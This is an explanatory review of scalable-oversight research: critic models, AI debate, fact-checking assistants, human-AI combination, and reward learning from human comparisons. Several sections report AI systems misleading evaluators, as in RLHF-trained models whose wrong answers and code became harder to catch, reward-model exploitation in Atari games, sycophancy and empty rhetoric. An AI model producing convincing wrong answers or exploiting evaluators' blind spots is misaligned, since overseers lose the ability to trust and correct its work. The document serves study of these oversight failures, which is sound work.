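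*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help people find faults in summaries. People received a question about a text and a summary answering it, and listed as many faults as they could find. Those who had help also saw up to eight criticisms from a model, with its estimate of how useful each one was, and could copy any of them into their list with one click. The researchers had asked some summary writers to include a hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was, which provided an answer key.

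People missed 73% of these planted flaws without help and 55% with it. They might have improved by accepting whatever the model wrote, so the writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. The writers considered 73% of the criticisms made without help valid, and 71% of those made with help.

People made more invalid criticisms with help, even though the percentage of criticisms that were valid stayed stable. They made an average of 0.62 valid criticisms per misleading summary without help and 0.96 with it. Together with the percentages, these averages imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Valid criticisms therefore increased by about half and invalid ones by about 70%.

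Every misleading summary did contain a flaw, so these invalid criticisms are not false alarms in the strict sense. People with help found something to criticise in model-written summaries 78% of the time, compared with 54% without help, and gave lower ratings. Those summaries had no answer key, so nobody can say how many of the extra objections were justified.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared code reviews by people, by an AI critic, and by the two together. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example and could run the code. Some started with a review written by CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their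 own.

CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people alone did. On another set of bugs, which contractors had found in ordinary ChatGPT output, people with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people without it. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, however, so adding a person to the critic did not reduce misses. The reviewers did remove some of CriticGPT's invented bugs and trivial complaints, but their reviews still contained more of these than the reviews people wrote alone.

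The critic also has a threshold of its own. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs and invented more. They generated many critiques of the same code and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + length bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus worked like a lower threshold, as the critic became more thorough but made more false claims. Reviews by people working with CriticGPT contained fewer false claims than equally thorough reviews by the critic alone. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for collecting training data.

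They also ran CriticGPT, without the step that chose among many critiques, on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. There was also no independent record of which contractor was right.

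An evaluator who receives a critique has to evaluate the critique too. In *EduPanel* (2026), a panel of three AI agents rated teaching videos, the researchers planted errors in some of the ratings, and experts then reviewed the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They often recognised an error without acting on it, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one.

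AI critics have improved since CriticGPT, so it is now harder for a person working with an AI critic to outperform the critic alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the combined list may also contain many invented errors. All seven errors that no system found were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Human reviewers who know what a paper should report might help most with omissions, but the study did not include human reviewers.

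### Debate and single advisers

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method for AI in 2018, assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the adviser with the wrong answer should usually lose, even when the judge could not have answered the question alone.

Most experiments with human judges use the QuALITY reading questions, which the advisers can answer from a text that the judge has not read. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges human-written arguments for the right answer and for a wrong one. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments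 and again found no benefit.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) held longer debates, mostly between experienced student debaters. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations for the judge. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. In other sessions, which researchers call consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

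The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with AI advisers. In that study, GPT-4-Turbo advisers generated 16 versions of each argument, and a second step selected the most persuasive. The study's human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw no arguments.

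| Advisers | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

With a single adviser, misses and false alarms can be counted separately. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. If the advisers argued for each side equally often, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges rejected the right answer about 12% of the time. Their sensitivity was therefore

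d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.12) = 0.25 − (−1.18) = 1.43.

In a debate, the judge can compare two arguments and knows that exactly one answer is right. The standard model predicts that a judge with this sensitivity will choose correctly in a share Φ(d′/√2) of debates, where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. This gives Φ(1.01) = 84%, which matches the judges' actual accuracy. For Khan and colleagues, a similar calculation from the 78% accuracy with a single adviser predicts at least 86% in debates, and the actual figure was 88%. The close match may be partly luck, since there were only 96 sessions with a single human adviser. But it suggests that judges may benefit mainly from hearing both sides, and gain little from the debaters' replies to each other.

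*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used language models as judges, helps to separate these effects. It compared advisers trained to win debates with advisers trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. In one version, both kinds of adviser used the same format, in which the judge read one argument for each answer and nobody could reply. Judges were equally accurate with both kinds at the start of training, but later did better with the advisers trained for debate. Training against an opponent seems to have made the arguments more informative even when nobody could rebut them. Among people, the evidence on hearing both sides without any exchange is mixed. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit, and the benefit that Recchia and colleagues found still needs confirmation.

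### Persuasive advisers

A more persuasive single adviser can make a judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues showed this with AI judges by having advisers generate more versions of an argument and keep the most convincing one. This selection helped advisers most when they were defending wrong answers, because they already argued well for right ones. The judge did not know whether the adviser was defending a right or wrong answer, and its accuracy fell. In debates, more persuasive advisers made the judge more accurate, because they improved more when defending the right answer.

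Experiments with human judges give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Michael and colleagues found that judges accepted only 13% of the wrong answers GPT-4 argued for, compared with 40% of those that people argued for. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges did better when it defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one. A developer who tested oversight with GPT-4 might therefore have overestimated how hard people are to deceive.

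The judges' mistakes suggest that an opponent helps by quoting evidence that an adviser defending the wrong answer leaves out. In 52% of the mistakes with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get important evidence out of such an adviser. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater had not made good use of the story, which happened in 46% of the mistakes. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, which left no time for a reply.

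### Why debate experiments disagree

The studies differ in how much evidence the judge could rely on. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse when advisers could not use quotations, because an adviser defending a wrong answer could then make up a different story. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repeated. This may explain why its debates helped judges less.

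The judges differed too. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, so they could learn. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. Debate may work less well with untrained judges, but the studies differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

Quotations from a hidden story also make the judge's job unusually simple, since the judge lacks information rather than skill. In Deception Chess, by contrast, a beginner could see the whole board and still be unable to tell which adviser was right. More recent experiments have tested debates without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Debate helped both sceptics and people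 who shared mainstream scientific views, but it helped the second group more.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main comparison, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, with a single adviser assigned to one of the two statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

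The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had only 92 people and the other group had 80. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy after debate is about 47% to 67%, so the participants may still have been no better than guessing. Some of the improvement may also have come from the low starting point, because a group that scores below 50% partly through bad luck will tend to score higher when it answers again. The final difference between the groups is about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8.

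Combining judgments gave better results. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 63%. These results fit the idea that some errors were independent and voting averaged them out.

Still, people would have done better by asking an AI and agreeing with it. Carro and colleagues also tested five commercial models as judges, and these chose the correct statement 85 to 93% of the time before reading a debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% for human judges with debate. But debate is meant for cases where people cannot assume that an AI will report what it knows. These experiments show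 that debate can help people resist an adviser assigned to mislead them, but not that it works better than deferring to an ordinary model that is trying to answer correctly.

### Fact-checking assistants

An assistant can make people more accurate overall while making them less accurate on the items it gets wrong. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described this problem in her talk *Scalable Oversight*, and her team later measured it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people recruited online whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI assistant divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as its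 confidence.

Nine separate groups of people each saw a different version of this material, and a tenth group saw none of it. The table shows three groups' accuracy on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident.

| What people saw | Assistant's verdict was right | Assistant's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
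| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |

People who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict followed it too readily. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that people might always defer to a persuasive answer. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better than people without help when the assistant was right, and no worse when it was wrong. This was the only version that significantly improved overall accuracy, which was 73.3%, compared with 69.3% without help.

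One group saw two full reports from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This one-round debate didn't help when the assistant was right or hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored it.

The table does not separate misses from false alarms. Its last column includes both false sentences the assistant passed and true ones it rejected, so the quotations may have helped people catch more false sentences or reject fewer true ones.

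### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

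*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the comparison for generative AI, using 420 newer papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, which the second figure requires. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Many of the tasks involved making something rather than judging it.

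A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if they make different errors. Suppose an AI judges 900 of 1,000 outputs correctly and a person judges 750 correctly. If the person also misjudges all 100 outputs that the AI gets wrong, choosing between their verdicts cannot improve on the AI. If the person judges 75 of those 100 correctly, choosing the correct verdict whenever either of them gave one would raise the total to 975.

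But someone also has to know whom to trust on each output. In the second case, the two disagree about 300 outputs, and the AI is right about 225 of them. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would give only 825 correct verdicts, fewer than always accepting the AI's.

The AI's own confidence can help if it is lower where the AI is more often wrong. Suppose the AI is unsure about 200 outputs and right about 130 of these, and right about 770 of the other 800. The person now judges only the 200 unsure cases:

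| Person's accuracy on the unsure cases | Correct verdicts in total |
|---|---|
| 75% | 920 |
| 65% | 900 |
| 60% | 890 |

Handing some outputs to a person helps if the person is right on more than 65% of them, even though the AI is right 90% of the time overall. If those outputs are also hard for people and their accuracy falls below 65%, handing them over makes the result worse.

Jain and colleagues used this method on 1,918 sentences. The AI alone judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among people. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. When the people also had search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

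The true gains may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the results. People also got better at the task during the study, and the group with quotations worked later than the group without help. In a final round, people working alone averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Combining unaided majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3%, so practice could account for about half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

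Most of the remaining errors were in the AI's confident verdicts, which people did not check. The figures imply that about 125 of the 1,638 confident verdicts were wrong, compared with about 43 of the 280 verdicts by people with quotations. Better help on the unsure cases could not remove those 125 errors. To find such errors, people would also have to check some of the confident verdicts, where errors are much rarer and the AI is usually more accurate than the person checking it.

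## What happens when a model is trained on these judgments

Developers also train models on evaluators' judgments, so one mistake can affect many outputs that the evaluator never sees. The harm depends on whether other evaluators make the same mistake and on how training turns their choices into a goal for the model.

### From comparisons to a trained model

An early experiment shows the process in a simple form. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained programs to play old video games without showing them the score. The programs first imitated recorded games by an expert and then learned from human judgments in four steps:

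1. An annotator watches two clips of the program's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and says which is better or that they are equally good.
2. A neural network called the reward model learns to give each clip a number, its reward, so that the clips the annotator prefers tend to get higher numbers.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the program's play to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible.
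4. The annotator compares clips of the new play, and the cycle repeats.

Developers train language models in much the same way, using pairs of written replies instead of clips.

The second step requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. If one output is better than another by Δ*r*, then

chance of choosing the better output = σ(*k*Δ*r*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

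The constant *k* describes how reliably people respond to a difference in quality. With *k* = 1, evaluators choose the better output 73% of the time if the quality gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3. Chess rating systems similarly convert the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score.

Developers normally use one *k* for every evaluator and every comparison. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that this assumes each output has a fixed true value, each evaluator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases for two outputs follows the same bell-shaped distribution for every prompt and pair of outputs. Under these assumptions, mistakes can be common only when two outputs are nearly equal in quality, and the better output always wins a majority if enough people vote, because σ(*k*Δ*r*) is above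 50% whenever *k* and Δ*r* are positive.

People's errors don't follow this pattern. Chess players blunder far more often in some positions than in others, and most of Recchia and colleagues' participants sided with the model when it was wrong. Ibarz and colleagues allowed for some mistakes by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. But they used the same rate for every pair of clips, which doesn't help if the mistakes are concentrated in particular pairs.

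### When the error rate depends on the comparison

In a hypothetical dataset, half of the comparisons are between a correct and an incorrect solution to an arithmetic problem, and evaluators choose the wrong one 5% of the time. The other half are between a correct answer without references and a wrong answer that cites invented studies, and evaluators choose the wrong one 60% of the time. The average error rate is 32.5%, which seems tolerable for noisy data.

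The table shows how often a majority of independent evaluators would choose the wrong output. The last column shows how often this would happen if the error rate were 32.5% for every comparison.

| Evaluators per comparison | Sums (5% error) | Invented studies (60% error) | Every comparison (32.5% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 73% | 13% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 98% | under 0.1% |

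If the error rate is the same everywhere, adding evaluators to each comparison removes nearly all the mistakes and leaves every ranking intact. In the mixed dataset, adding evaluators makes wrong labels on the invented studies almost certain, and the overall share of wrong labels rises from 32.5% with one evaluator per comparison to about 49% with 101.

A reward model with *k* = 1 learns the sizes of these majorities as differences in quality. It scores the correct sum 2.94 higher than the wrong one (ln(0.95/0.05)), but it scores the answer with invented studies 0.41 higher than the correct one (ln(0.60/0.40)). If the error rate were 32.5% in every comparison, it would always score the correct output 0.73 higher.

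Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts human choices kept out of the training data, but this would not reveal the problem. In this example, a reward model that scores the invented studies higher matches 95% of the choices about sums and 60% of the others, or 77.5% overall. A reward model that is always right matches only 67.5%, so developers would choose the one that favors invented studies.

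Error rates below 50% can also do harm if they differ from one quality to another. Suppose evaluators choose the more polite of two otherwise equal replies 95% of the time, but choose the correct one over an otherwise equal wrong one only 60% of the time, because the errors are hard to see. A reward model that adds up the two qualities gives politeness a weight of 2.94 and correctness a weight of 0.41, so it scores a polite wrong reply above a blunt correct one, even if correctness matters much more. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly, whatever the size of the gaps between their scores. In this example, the majority is right in every comparison people made, but the weights are so far off that the reward model gets the ranking wrong for a pair nobody compared.

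Optimisation then leads the model being trained to produce more of whatever earns a high reward, including outputs that the reward model overrates. In the first example, that model would learn to do sums correctly but also to invent studies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how the same process can increase uncritical agreement with users, which can reinforce their mistaken beliefs.

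### Label mistakes in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues could count the annotators' mistakes because video games record a score. The annotators, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs.

To find out how much such mistakes matter, the researchers replaced the annotators with a program that labelled clips according to the score, and made it err at various rates. Error rates of 5 to 10% had little effect in most of the nine games but did significant harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This may be because points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and few labels are informative.

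Unlike these simulated mistakes, some of the real ones were not random. Human labels gave clearly worse results than score-based labels in three games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the score doesn't penalise death, and the program became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The annotators were teaching a slightly different goal from the one the score measures, which is a systematic error if the score is treated as the correct answer. The size of the harm is uncertain because the researchers had only one run with human labels for each game.

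When the researchers skipped the fourth step, in which annotators judge the new play, and trained new programs with a finished reward model, the predicted reward rose in three games while the actual score collapsed. The programs had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. The problem did not persist when labelling continued, because annotators could mark down the bad play once it became common. This works only if annotators can recognise that the play is bad.

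### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues studied tasks where errors are harder to see. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. They were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The answer key for each problem was a set of tests, 34 on average.

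The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming. They dropped those who did badly on ten practice items, for example by agreeing blindly or submitting verdicts that ChatGPT seemed to have written. The rest judged outputs from models before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Both tasks used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on human verdicts about answers and arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers simulated evaluators by rewarding any program that passed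 the two easiest tests. Real people did the final evaluation in all three cases.

| | Reading, trained on verdicts | Reading, trained on general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis that discusses the experiment, gives a fall of 1.8 points for the reading model trained on general preferences. Together with the changes in approval and in the error rate, this shows where the extra approval came from. Approval plus the error rate equals the share of correct answers plus twice the share of answers that are wrong and accepted, so

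rise in wrong answers accepted = (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points.

Almost the entire 9.4-point rise in approval therefore consists of wrong answers.

After the reading model was trained on verdicts, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Greater willingness to accept answers can't fully explain this error rate, because the model was right about half the time, so someone who accepted every answer would have been wrong only about half the time.

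Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so the results don't seem to come from a few gullible people. Less effort doesn't seem to explain them either, since evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer checking programs after the model was trained than before (558 seconds instead of 540). In the reading task, the trained model contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

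For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key. These models became more correct and the miss rate rose much less, which suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from training itself. The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

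*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that a model became less honest as its ratings rose. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses got the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a test about products for sale, it used empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language more often. The paper did not measure how often people accepted false statements because of this language.

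### The dispute about the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined Wen and colleagues' code and argued that the training was unrealistic in ways Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention. In the reading task, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check these shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 89% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

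The programming task had milder faults. The training software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on the programming task.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on general preferences with three changes. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, used a newer model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

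This is strong evidence that the original model failed to improve because it lacked the text, but weaker evidence about why the model learned to exploit the reward. When the critics removed the full passages again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore explain part of the difference, and the critics did not test which. This result does not support their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible.

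They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows the miss rate after the corrected training. A more accurate model can still defend its remaining errors more convincingly. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the miss rate rose from 47% to 70%, evaluators would catch a smaller share of the errors but accept wrong answers in 20% of all cases, down from 24%.

Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, an online forum. They said that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, meant to represent people who have no time to check a long text, and that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people or prompted it to do so. They also argued that cutting off long texts is common in widely used training software, even if the largest companies can avoid it. A reader of the post objected that the paper had presented its set-up as standard practice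 and that other researchers cite it as a natural example.

The objection is fair, since the paper describes its training process as standard. The experiment supports the narrower claim that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the reward can't depend on correctness, as with the invented studies in the worked example. The two sides disagree about how often ordinary training resembles this experiment, which neither has measured. The critics did not dispute that evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, or that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

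### Giving some labels less weight

One remedy is to use a different *k* for different kinds of comparison. In the example of politeness and correctness, developers would set a small *k* for correctness because evaluators respond only weakly to large differences in it. The reward model would then learn a large gap in quality from a 60% majority for the correct reply. This solves the problem if the developers know the right *k*.

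But no positive *k* can represent evaluators who are wrong more often than right. Setting *k* to zero makes the reward model ignore the comparisons with invented studies. To learn the correct ranking from these labels, it would need a negative *k*, which reverses them. Developers therefore have to know whether the evaluators are wrong more than half the time, not just that they are unreliable.

Weighting labels by the evaluators' confidence would avoid the need to estimate *k*, but it fails when people are confidently wrong. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence after Wen and colleagues trained their reading model, so confidence weights would have given these labels extra influence. Evaluators on the programming task more often chose 75%, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the confidence-weighted votes of people with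 AI help were also overconfident. Both experiments collected confidence ratings from real people, but neither trained a model on the weighted labels.

### A training method that tolerates uneven errors

Another approach changes how the reward model learns from a label. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give it a penalty *L* for each comparison:

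*L* = 1 − *y* × tanh(α × reward gap).

Here *y* is 1 if the evaluator preferred the first option and −1 if they preferred the second, and α controls how sharply the penalty responds to the gap. The penalties for the two possible labels always add up to 2. If *L* is the penalty for the correct label and evaluators give the wrong one with probability η, the average penalty is

(1 − η)*L* + η(2 − *L*) = (1 − 2η)*L* + 2η.

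The correct penalty *L* is multiplied by 0.9 when the error rate is 5% and by 0.2 when it is 40%. In both cases, the reward model still does best by ranking the pair correctly. When the error rate is 60%, *L* is multiplied by −0.2, so the model does best by ranking the pair wrongly.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that labeling mistakes do not change which reward model is best, as long as the error rate, which can vary between pairs, is below 50% for every pair. The proof also requires that some available reward model ranks every pair correctly, and it applies in the limit where α becomes very large. The standard method has no such guarantee. Its penalty keeps growing as the reward model disagrees more strongly with a label, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence.

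In three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, reward models trained this way performed as well as standard ones or better. The paper's experiment with 11 practitioners tested only whether a related score helps people set rewards by hand. The guarantee would help with labels that are merely unreliable, but not with the comparisons that involve invented studies.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

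Labels can also be interpreted in light of what the evaluator could see and what they believed. If someone accepts an answer because of an invented statistic, their approval shows only that they think the answer would be right if the statistic were genuine. A reward model that accounted for this would not count the approval as evidence that the statistic is true, and would give more weight to approvals from people who had checked it.

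To do this, the developers need to know what each evaluator checked and what they accepted without checking. Evaluators' own explanations are unreliable, since Wu's participants readily justified choices they had not made. If nobody checked the statistic, even developers with a perfect model of the evaluators' beliefs could learn only that the approval is uninformative, not whether the statistic is correct. None of the training experiments described above tested this approach, with real or simulated labels.

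### Mixing in items with known answers

Developers can measure evaluators' errors directly by placing comparisons with known answers among the real ones. This can reveal that evaluators are wrong more often than right, which agreement among them would not show. But developers have to analyse different kinds of comparison separately, because an average can hide a high error rate on one kind. In the worked example, pooling all the known answers would give an average error rate of 32.5%, which looks harmless.

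The test also needs enough items to show whether evaluators are wrong more often than right. If they misjudge 15 of 25 comparisons involving invented studies, the 95% interval for their error rate is about 41% to 77% (by Wilson's method), so they might still be right more often than not. If they misjudge 60 of 100, the interval is about 50% to 69%, which is barely enough to conclude that they are usually wrong. A developer who also wanted separate figures for tired or distressed raters, whose preferences may shift together, would need many more comparisons.

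There is some evidence that known answers can help correct human judgments, but it doesn't come from training a model on the corrected labels. Epping and colleagues used known answers to correct people's judgments of cell images, which sharply reduced misses. Wen and colleagues used them only to screen evaluators, which removes careless people but not the errors that careful people share. The evaluators who passed still missed up to 70% of the wrong answers after the model was trained.

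The measurements also go out of date as the model changes. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the miss rate rose from about 47% before the model was trained on general preferences to 70% afterwards. Developers therefore have to collect new known-answer items from the model's latest outputs, much as Ibarz and colleagues' annotators had to judge new play. Establishing the correct answers for these items becomes harder as the model produces work that only a few experts can check.
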